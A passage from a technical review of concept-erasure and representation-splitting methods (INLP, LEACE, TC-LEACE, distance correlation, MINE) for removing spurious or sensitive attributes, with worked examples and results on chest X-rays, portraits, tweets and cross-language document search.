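For a balanced binary attribute, an accuracy clearly below 50% also counts as leakage, because reversing the attacker's answers would make it accurate.

The comparison with ordinary training matters because accuracy can improve without the representation changing. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) applied newly trained attackers to several methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers. Some methods improved worst-group accuracy, but within each class, the attackers recovered the spurious attribute about as well as they did after ordinary training.

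## Erasing a concept after training, and why probes mislead

Erasure leaves the trained encoder unchanged and applies a fixed transformation that maps each representation h to a vector h′, from which Z should be harder to recover. The prediction head then uses h′. The encoder is not trained against an adversary, so erasure avoids the instability of adversarial training. An analyst can also apply erasure to an encoder that someone else trained, given some examples labelled with Z.

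Most erasers are designed to achieve linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of Z from h′ does better than a constant one. This is a natural goal when the prediction head is a single linear layer, because such a head can use only linear information.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

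1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict Z from the representation.
2. Subtract the part of every representation that lies along w: h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]·w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

After the second step, w·h′ is zero for every input, so the classifier gives all inputs the same score. (The vectors with w·h = 0 form the null space of w, hence the name.) One round is rarely enough, because other directions also carry information about Z.

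Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of erasure, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%.

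Another test used tweets labelled with their sentiment and the writer's race, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. The team varied the association between race and sentiment, erased information about race from a trained classifier's hidden layer, and retrained the final layer. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates.

| Share of positive tweets from Black writers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
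|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Erasure barely reduced accuracy when race and sentiment were unrelated, but lowered it by 17 points, to 67%, when they were most strongly associated. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from using race. But 67% is well below the 76% that the ordinary classifier reached on balanced data, which suggests that erasure removed information about sentiment too.

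Ravfogel and colleagues also warned that an attribute can be predictable within one class even when it isn't across the whole dataset, as gender might be within nurses' biographies. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen class.

### Erasing with a single projection

Later methods remove far fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, based on the difference between the groups' averages, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP while disturbing other relations between words less.

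*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced RLACE, which treats the choice of projection as a game. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes it as

min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

Here θ is a linear adversary that predicts Z, and P is a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions. The encoder stays frozen, so only the projection is trained against the adversary. The set of projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches the larger set that includes all such mixtures. In its tests, removing a single dimension was enough to keep linear classifiers from predicting gender.

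In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with a formula. They first proved that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for every value of Z. Equal averages imply guarding because, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor's average loss on a group of examples with the same Z is at least its loss on the group's average representation. If all groups have the same average, the predictor therefore can't do better than making one constant prediction, the one it gives for that average.

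Equal averages also mean that the covariance between h′ and Z is zero. Many linear transformations achieve this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the average representation. W whitens the data, which means it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. P projects onto the directions that covary with Z after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula therefore finds the part of h that covaries with Z and subtracts it. For a binary Z and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it reduces to

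h′ = h − c·[cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)]/[cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c is the covariance between h and Z.

Suppose the representation in the 1,000-image example has two coordinates. The first, t, is 1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one. The second, s, is 1 with a drain and −1 without. They match in 95% of images, so their covariance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With Z also coded as 1 and −1, c = (0.9, 1), and the formula gives h′ = (t − 0.9s, 0).

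| Image | Number | t before | t − 0.9s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 475 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 25 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Healthy lung, drain | 25 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 475 | −1 | −0.1 |

The average is now zero both with and without a drain, so no linear predictor of the drain beats a constant. But the two common groups, which were 2 apart, are now 0.2 apart, so a little noise would mix them up.

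LEACE compared well with older methods on real data. To erase parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some linear information. In a test on biographies, erasing gender reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%. Hiding gender in the data as a whole did not stop the new classifier from treating men and women differently within professions.

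### Nonlinear attackers and nonlinear erasers

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the example, an attacker that checks whether the value is 0.1 or −1.9 detects every drain. Nonlinear erasers are designed to prevent this. But Belrose and colleagues suspect that no eraser can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless the analyst knows in detail how the data arose. They also note that erasers built for one kernel (one family of nonlinear functions) do not work well against others.

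*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies a version of LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions similar, as measured by the MMD. LEACE comes first because matching by MMD alone can leave the averages slightly different. The number of dimensions kept sets the balance between removing Z and preserving everything else.

Perfect erasure would leave no information about Z that any attacker could recover. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that a perfectly erased representation can retain at most H(h | Z) bits of information about the original representation h, which is the uncertainty about h that remains once Z is known. Suppose there are four equally common representations, two from patients with drains and two from patients without. Identifying one of the four takes two bits, and knowing whether the patient has a drain provides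 one of them, so erasure can preserve at most one bit. An eraser reaches this limit by mapping one representation from each group to one output and the other two to a second output, so that each output is equally common with and without a drain.

This works when the groups' distributions have the same shape, so each representation in one group has an equally common partner in the other. Otherwise, the paper's method pairs them partly at random and loses more information. In the paper's tests on artificial data, INLP and LEACE leaked Z to nonlinear attackers, two existing nonlinear methods lost much of the useful information, and the new method avoided both problems. On real text embeddings, the new method leaked less than the others, but there it had to estimate the distributions from samples.

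The limit also applies to information in general, not specifically to information about the diagnosis. In the four-representation example, suppose each group has one diseased and one healthy patient. An eraser could give one output to the diseased patient who has a drain and the healthy patient who doesn't, and another output to the remaining two. It would retain one bit, but its output would no longer predict the disease.

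Quadratic erasure, a step between linear and perfect erasure, equalises the groups' covariances as well as their averages. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived a formula for this, called QLEACE, and tested whether networks could still learn to classify images after using it to erase class information from the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two modern image networks at first learned more slowly than on any other version of the data. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited images.

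Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE transforms each class differently, so the transformation itself can reveal the class. For example, pixel values lie in a fixed range, and each transformation stretches and tilts that range differently, which a flexible network can learn to detect. A variant that transforms all classes alike avoids this leak, but it leaves some quadratic information and in most cases slowed learning less than LEACE did. LEACE consistently slowed learning but did not prevent it.

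### Why a probe for Z uses task features

INLP and adversarial training both use a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from the representation, to determine what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that the probe can use the wrong features even under ideal conditions. They assumed that the representation has separate task features and Z features, and that a linear probe can predict Z perfectly from the Z features alone, so also using the task features would not improve its accuracy.

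The probe may use them anyway because it maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the closest training points. Suppose these points lie at distance g from the boundary of a probe that uses only the Z features, and their task feature also points towards the correct value of Z, with strength m. Tilting the probe by a small angle α towards the task feature changes the distance to

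g·cos α + m·sin α

The tilt subtracts about gα²/2 from the margin and adds about mα, so a small enough tilt always increases the margin. With g = 1 and m = 0.5, a tilt of 10 degrees raises it from 1 to 1.07. The task feature only has to agree with Z for the points closest to the boundary, which is likely when Y and Z are associated.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a classifier that predicts a person's profession. Gender is the concept to erase. The representation has one coordinate for profession and one for gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first, so it is already fair. A good probe for gender would use only the second coordinate, but the actual probe also uses the first. Suppose its weights are (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession but different genders might have the representations (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Subtracting the part along the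 probe's direction turns these into (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.8, −0.6). The classifier now predicts different professions for them, so erasing gender this way has made it unfair.

Their theorem on null-space projection generalises this example. If the probe uses both task and Z features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo the damage. If it uses only the task features, the projection damages those and leaves the Z features untouched. Each projection along a new direction also shortens any representation with a component in that direction, so enough rounds can reduce the representations to zero.

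The theorem on adversarial removal assumes a frozen representation followed by a trainable linear layer, a task classifier and an adversarial probe. Under these assumptions, besides the desired layer, which removes the Z features, there is another layer that keeps some of them, gives the probe exactly the same accuracy and gives the task classifier a larger margin. The probe's accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two layers. Under further assumptions about the points closest to the boundaries, the layer that keeps some Z features also scores better on the full adversarial objective. In the profession example, both layers would reduce the probe to 50% accuracy and predict profession perfectly, but training would favor the one that still uses gender.

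### Testing erasers on clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice, using three real datasets and an artificial one:

- On MNLI, the task was to detect contradictions, and the concept to remove was negation words.
- On two sets of tweets, the tasks and concepts followed Elazar and Goldberg's experiments: user mentions with the writer's gender, and sentiment with race.
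- On the artificial texts, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length.

They varied the share of examples in which Y and Z match from 50% (no association) upwards.

To measure reliance on Z, they defined a spuriousness score based on the minority examples, those in which Y and Z do not match:

ψ(f) = |1 − (minority accuracy of f)/(minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

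A clean classifier is one that does not use Z. They trained it only on examples with a single value of Z, where Z cannot help predict the label. If the core rule from the 1,000-image example is the clean classifier, the rule that uses Z scores 1, and a classifier with 80% minority accuracy scores 1 − 80/90, or 0.11.

Clean classifiers can also be used to test any erasure method. A clean classifier does not use Z, so erasing Z should leave it unchanged, or at least not make it start using Z. INLP failed this test. On the artificial texts, the task accuracy of clean classifiers eventually fell to 50%, and it fell sooner when the association was stronger. On MNLI it fell to random guessing at every level of association above 50%, and on both sets of tweets it fell below 60%.

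Stopping early does not solve the problem. In the artificial texts with an 80% match, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the length of a sentence changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. Accuracy dropped even though the classifiers had never used the concept. This undermines amnesic probing, which erases a concept with INLP and takes a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it.

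Adversarial training did somewhat better on MNLI, where it lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. The probe's accuracy stopped falling near the share of examples in which Y and Z match. The label alone predicts Z that well, so this accuracy is consistent with both success and failure. On both sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the spuriousness score. On the artificial texts, the score was zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training. Clean classifiers also relied more on negation words once adversarial training began.

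These INLP tests kept the final layer frozen, while Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it, so part of the lost accuracy may come from a layer that no longer fits its input. But retraining cannot restore information that the projections have destroyed, and their results on tweets show a large loss even after retraining. The proofs assume a frozen representation, but the adversarial experiments trained real networks without this restriction. The score also has a practical weakness, because in the 1,000-image example a clean classifier would have to learn from only 25 diseased patients without drains, or 25 healthy patients with them.

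### Hiding Z overall or within each label

A better probe would not remove the conflict between hiding Z and preserving the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, distinguish two kinds of linear guardedness. Global guardedness makes the average representation the same for every value of Z in the data as a whole. Within-label guardedness requires this only among examples with the same label. They measure the association between Y and Z by the difference in base rates,

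β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

and prove that if β is not zero, a representation cannot satisfy both kinds while keeping any linear information about the task.

To see why, take a linear score that averages d higher for diseased patients than for healthy ones, and whose average within each diagnosis is the same with and without a drain. If the share of diseased patients is higher by β among patients with drains, the average score of patients with drains is higher by βd. Global guardedness requires the averages with and without drains to be equal, so βd = 0. If β is not zero, d must be zero, and the score does not separate the diseased from the healthy on average. An eraser that achieves global guardedness therefore either removes the linear task signal or leaves Z linearly detectable within at least one label. Z remains detectable within a label in the LEACE example, where patients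 with a collapsed lung score 0.1 with a drain and 1.9 without.

He and colleagues also derived how much accuracy this costs. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four combinations of Y and Z, and the diseased average Δ standard deviations higher than the healthy. Among patients with the same drain status, a random diseased patient outscores a random healthy one with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To equalise the groups' averages, global guardedness has to lower the scores of patients with drains by βΔ relative to the others. This changes the result for pairs with different drain status:

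- A diseased patient with a drain outscores a healthy patient without one with probability Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).
- A diseased patient without a drain outscores a healthy patient with one with probability Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2).

For Δ = 2 and β = 0.77, ranking accuracy is 0.92 when both patients have the same drain status. It falls to 0.63 for pairs that follow the association and rises to 0.99 for pairs that go against it. The gain hardly offsets the loss because, in the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 39% of all pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient follow the association and only 0.6% go against it.

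Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), is meant to achieve within-label guardedness. It computes the covariance between h and Z separately for each label, which gives at most two directions when Y and Z are binary, and removes those directions with the LEACE formula. Fitting it requires examples labelled with both Y and Z, but applying it to new inputs requires neither label. In the two-coordinate example, the only direction that covaries with the drain within a label is (0, 1), and TC-LEACE gives h′ = (t, 0.9t). Diseased and healthy examples stay as far apart as before, and h′ contains no information about the drain beyond what the diagnosis provides.

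### Chest X-rays and portraits

The X-ray data came from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of 19,237 images, 3,196 showed a pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a chest drain, and 1,253 showed both, which gives β = 0.77. He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder trained on other chest X-rays. They then trained new diagnostic classifiers and attackers on the erased representations. All figures in the table are AUCs.

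| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| With drain, against healthy without | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Without drain, against healthy without | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

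The second and third rows break down the linear classifier's results. As the formula predicts, LEACE did the most damage to the pairs that follow the association. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall loss and left no more within-label leakage than LEACE. But the linear classifier's AUC for the patients who matter most, those with a pneumothorax and no drain, was highest without erasure. The neural network lost little accuracy under either method, so most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form.

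Within each diagnosis, the attacker could still predict the drain from the LEACE representations with a score of 0.771, but two common checks would have missed this. A linear attacker tested on the same data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the formula guarantees. On all patients together, the attacker scored 0.804, which looks harmless because guessing the drain from the true diagnosis alone would score 0.886. Testing all patients together would also make TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the association between the diagnosis and the drain.

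TC-LEACE has to estimate a separate direction for healthy patients, and only about 100 healthy patients with drains were available for fitting. This may explain why a linear attacker did slightly better within diagnoses after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606). When the team fitted the erasers on the same representations they later attacked, the linear attacker dropped to about chance after TC-LEACE but still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups after LEACE. An older method, which subtracts the whole average difference between patients with and without drains, increased leakage within diagnoses, raising a neural network's AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure, depending on the encoder.

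*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduced SPLINCE, a projection that removes the covariance with Z and keeps the covariance with Y unchanged. In that paper's tests, it tended to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better than earlier erasers when Y and Z were strongly associated. It still aims for global guardedness, so it has to leave within-label leakage. For a binary Z, it removes the same direction as LEACE, so linear classifiers retrained without regularisation make identical predictions after either method. On the X-rays, the AUC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. In the two-coordinate example, SPLINCE keeps the same quantity, t − 0.9s, and only scales it up. Its advantage therefore depends on regularisation or on keeping a head from before the erasure.

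He and colleagues repeated their comparison on CelebA with 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders. After LEACE, a linear attacker on new portraits scored only 0.538 to 0.554, but the strongest attackers reached 0.860 to 0.900 within labels, keeping at least 91.5% of their original advantage over chance. Most of these pairs were only weakly associated, so erasure reduced accuracy only slightly and left little for TC-LEACE to recover. In the most strongly associated third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss between images with different values of Z. Across all pairs, its improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and for the weakest associations it did slightly worse.

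### Document search across languages

Linear erasure works much better when Z has little to do with the content and the task uses only linear information. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to document embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts and can be compared by their dot product. These embeddings often place documents close together because they share a language or source, even when their subjects differ.

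One test used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Given a summary in one language, the system had to find the summary of the same case in another. The table shows how often the correct summary ranked first for German and Italian.

| Embedding model | Before erasing language | After |
|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| E5-base | 12.4% | 74.9% |
| Nomic-v2 | 60.0% | 76.5% |
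| MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Erasure cannot add information that an embedding lacks, as the last row shows. But when the embedding already represented the content in both languages, removing the language signal made that content usable. Fan and colleagues also erased source information from embeddings of US Supreme Court summaries and of a mixture of news articles, congressional bills and executive orders. Search on the court summaries improved for every model, and clusters in the mixed collection matched the documents' topics better.

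The court data suit LEACE because the same cases appear in each language, so a document's language is nearly unrelated to its content and β is close to zero. The gains were also larger when a single direction explained more of the variation between embeddings (r = 0.79). In the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. Erasers fitted on one collection did not lower scores on unrelated search and similarity benchmarks.

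The method needs a label for each document's source or language, and enough documents for each label. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also note that Huang and colleagues (2024) had mixed results when erasing language for multilingual search, possibly because short queries behave differently from full documents.

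## Splitting the representation into task and nuisance parts

Adversarial training and erasure both try to remove Z from the representation. Latent-space splitting keeps Z but confines it to a separate part. The encoder outputs two vectors, z₁ and z₂ (these are parts of h(x), not values of Z). One prediction head predicts the label Y from z₁, and another predicts the nuisance attribute Z from z₂. A penalty discourages dependence between the two vectors. To label new inputs, the classifier uses only z₁. The full loss for a batch is

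L = ½·[average ℓ(c₁(z₁), Y) + average ℓ(c₂(z₂), Z)] + λ·D(z₁, z₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two heads, ℓ is cross-entropy, D measures dependence and λ sets its weight.

Without D, z₁ could contain Z as well as the core feature, because Z helps to predict Y. The second head is also needed, because otherwise the encoder could make D zero by keeping z₂ constant and encoding everything in z₁. With both, z₂ has to represent Z, so a z₁ that is independent of z₂ contains no information about Z.

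### Distance correlation

D has to detect nonlinear dependence, since a penalty on ordinary correlation would leave the same gap as linear erasure. One option is distance correlation, which *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) introduced. It lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the two vectors are independent. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, describe how to compute it from n examples:

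1. Make a table of the distances between the z₁ vectors of every two examples, and another for their z₂ vectors.
2. Centre each table. From every entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the two centred tables entry by entry and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance, dCov²(z₁, z₂).
4. Rescale it and take the square root:

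dCor² = dCov²(z₁, z₂) / √[dCov²(z₁, z₁) · dCov²(z₂, z₂)]

Distance correlation is large when examples that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. If z₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and z₂ is its square, their ordinary correlation is zero even though z₁ completely determines z₂. Their distance correlation is 0.56.

This method doesn't require training an extra network, but its computation grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch of 900 images needs two tables of 810,000 entries each. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) mentions a faster algorithm that takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the batch size, but it works only when each of the two variables being compared is a single number.

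With a fixed number of examples, the measured distance correlation between two long vectors is close to 1 even if they are independent (*An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications*, 2017). Székely and Rizzo centre the tables differently, which removes the bias from the squared distance covariance. Real dependence is also harder to detect in long vectors. In a simulation in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, two vectors had only their first coordinate in common. With 100 examples, a test based on distance correlation always detected the dependence when the vectors had one coordinate, but only about 30% of the time when they had eight.

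### Estimating mutual information with a network

Mutual information measures how much knowing one vector reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(z₁; z₂) = H(z₁) − H(z₁ | z₂)

Mutual information is also zero only when the variables are independent, and it is easy to calculate when they have only a few possible values. In the 1,000-image example, if z₁ is exactly the diagnosis and z₂ exactly the drain, it is 0.693 − 0.199, or about 0.49.

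For vectors of continuous numbers, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed training a second network T to estimate it. Their method, MINE, compares real pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same input, with shuffled pairs, in which z₂ comes from another input in the batch. For any T,

I(z₁; z₂) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

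Training adjusts T to make the right-hand side as large as possible by giving real pairs higher scores. The best T is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's frequency among real pairs to its frequency among shuffled ones. In the example, matching values make up 95% of real pairs but 50% of shuffled ones, so their score is log 1.9 = 0.64. Mismatched values get log 0.1 = −2.30. The average score over real pairs is then 0.49, and the second term is zero, so the bound equals the true mutual information.

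In training, T raises this estimate and the encoder lowers it, so MINE has the same weakness as an adversary. The estimate is only a lower bound, and Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the mutual information falls. The encoder may only have found a form of dependence that T cannot detect. Small batches also bias the gradient, because the formula takes the logarithm of a batch average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over earlier batches.

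The main drawback is the time needed to train T. Müller and Berens trained it on additional batches after every encoder update. On handwritten digits, MINE took 501 minutes to converge, compared with 6 minutes for distance correlation and 1 minute for ordinary training. On chest X-rays, the times were 52, 14 and 6 minutes.

### When the label and the nuisance are associated

The value of 0.49 in the example is for a perfect split, in which z₁ holds only the diagnosis and z₂ only the drain, so a penalty on dependence penalises the solution it is meant to find. Funke and colleagues proved that if Y and Z share information and z₁ and z₂ are exactly independent, at least one of the vectors must lose information about its own target.

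They illustrated the loss with a linear model that estimates two attributes from noisy measurements. The attributes had a correlation of 0.8 in training. The table shows how much of their variation the model explained.

| Training objective | Test correlation 0.8 | Test correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction, with z₁ and z₂ independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction, with conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

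The prediction-only model used each attribute to help estimate the other, so it did worse when the correlation disappeared. Requiring exact independence gave worse results in both settings. The third objective requires z₁ and z₂ to be independent among examples with the same Y, and among those with the same Z. A perfect split satisfies this condition.

To enforce conditional independence in neural networks, Funke and colleagues trained an adversary to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, shuffling only among examples with the same attribute value. In one CelebA test, smiling was correlated with being male in the training data. A split network without the penalty failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional version. The shuffling works only for attributes with separate categories, needs enough examples in each category, and takes more computation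 as the number of categories grows.

The simpler solution is to rebalance the training data so that Y and Z are no longer associated. A perfect split then has zero mutual information and zero distance correlation between its two parts, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the two heads.

### Independence does not identify the core feature

Two vectors can be independent even if each mixes the true causes. Suppose the causes are independent standard normal variables, a and b. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, but each depends on both causes. An encoder that outputs these mixtures satisfies any independence penalty as well as one that outputs a and b.

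Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this for methods that have no labels for the causes. Any two or more independent continuous causes can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every output depends on every cause, yet the data look exactly the same. It is therefore impossible to tell which version is right from unlabelled data alone, without some further assumption about the data and the model.

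They also tested whether common methods succeed in practice, since real data might have helpful structure. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the causes. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. None of the scores that can be computed without labels reliably identified the good models. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen ones on another only 59% of the time, even when both were scored with the same measure.

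The split design avoids this problem by using labels for both Y and Z, but the labels help only if the training data contain exceptions to the association. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no one else did, the two heads would have identical targets, and nothing would indicate which vector should represent the collapsed lung.

### Predicting sound from coloured shapes

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, studied this extreme case. Their networks predict sound from video instead of classifying it, but the shortcut has the same form. One experiment used eight computer-drawn arrangements of blobs, each with its own sound. Each arrangement always had the same colour in training but a random colour in testing.

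One network split its representation into a shared code of 6 numbers and a private code of 32. It was trained to reconstruct the picture, and it predicted the sound from the shared code alone. The shared code was meant to hold the arrangement, which the picture and sound have in common, and leave the colour to the private code. Another network was trained on pairs of pictures that differed only in colour, with a pair-consistency loss on the predicted sound.

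| Network | Error with training colours | Error with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 1.042 |
| Small representation (6 numbers) | 0.011 | 1.155 |
| Shared and private codes | 0.010 | 1.119 |
| Random recolouring | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Xu and colleagues proved that splitting alone cannot rule out this failure. If colour determines the arrangement in training, a shared code that contains only colour predicts the sound as well as one that contains only the arrangement, and is just as compact. Recolouring works because it adds examples in which colour no longer matches the arrangement. The split network had no colour labels and no penalty on dependence, so the experiment does not directly test the supervised design. But because colour and arrangement were perfectly associated, colour labels would have added no information beyond the arrangement.

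A few real exceptions to the shortcut can also be enough to make an ordinary network rely less on it. In a simpler simulation without pictures, colour matched the event behind the sound in 99% of training examples. The network's error with random colours fell from 0.052 after 400 training steps to 0.0015 after 6,000. When colour matched the event in every training example, the error rose from 0.105 to 0.132. However, the event predicted the sound almost perfectly in this simulation. When the core feature is less reliable than the shortcut, as in the 1,000-image example, longer training does not push the network to switch to the core feature.

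The consistency loss worked better on the final predictions than on the internal representations. In the same simulation with a perfect association, comparing predictions reduced the error to 0.0011, while comparing representations left it at 0.0140. Adding the recoloured examples to the training data, with their correct sounds, did about as well as the loss on predictions (0.0012). The loss had an advantage only when most examples lacked a recorded sound, because it can also use unlabelled pairs.

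The results were less clear for MMAudio, a pretrained network that generates sound for real videos. Changing a video's colours changed the type of sound in 54% of cases, but random noise of the same strength did so in 65%. The network was therefore sensitive to changes of any kind, and the test does not show a specific colour shortcut. Fine-tuning with recoloured videos made the network less sensitive to greyscale versions (from 71% to 54%) but not to changed colours. It also made the network less sensitive to playing the video backwards, which should affect the sound.

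### A benchmark on digits, X-rays and eye scans

Müller and Berens compared split networks with adversarial training and rebalancing on three datasets:

| Dataset | Label Y | Nuisance attribute Z |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
| OCT (scans of the retina) | Drusen, which are deposits under the retina | An artificial image filter |

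Müller and Berens sampled the training data so that Y and Z matched in 95% of images and each was evenly balanced, as in the 1,000-image example. They trained each method five times, holding out a different fifth of the data for validation each time. For the medical images, no patient appeared in both the training and validation data. From each run, they kept the version with the lowest validation loss and tested it on three sets: the dataset's original test images, a balanced set, and an inverted set in which Y and Z matched in only 5% of images.

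The encoder output four numbers, two for z₁ and two for z₂. "Ordinary training" here means the split network with both heads but no penalty. The adversarial network used gradient reversal and an undivided representation. Rebalancing meant repeating images from the rare combinations. The table shows average AUCs for predicting Y.

| Method | Digits, balanced | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, inverted |
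|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
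| Mutual information | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The original test sets were much less informative. For X-rays, each method's score on the original set matched its score on the balanced set to two decimal places. The original eye scans lacked the artificial filter, and every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 on them.

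Rebalancing alone accounts for most of the improvement. On inverted X-rays, it raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84. The best split networks reached 0.85, but that difference is much smaller than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05). On digits, the difference was also only 0.01. The penalties clearly helped only on the eye scans, where rebalancing alone averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09, while rebalancing with distance correlation scored 0.98 and hardly varied between runs.

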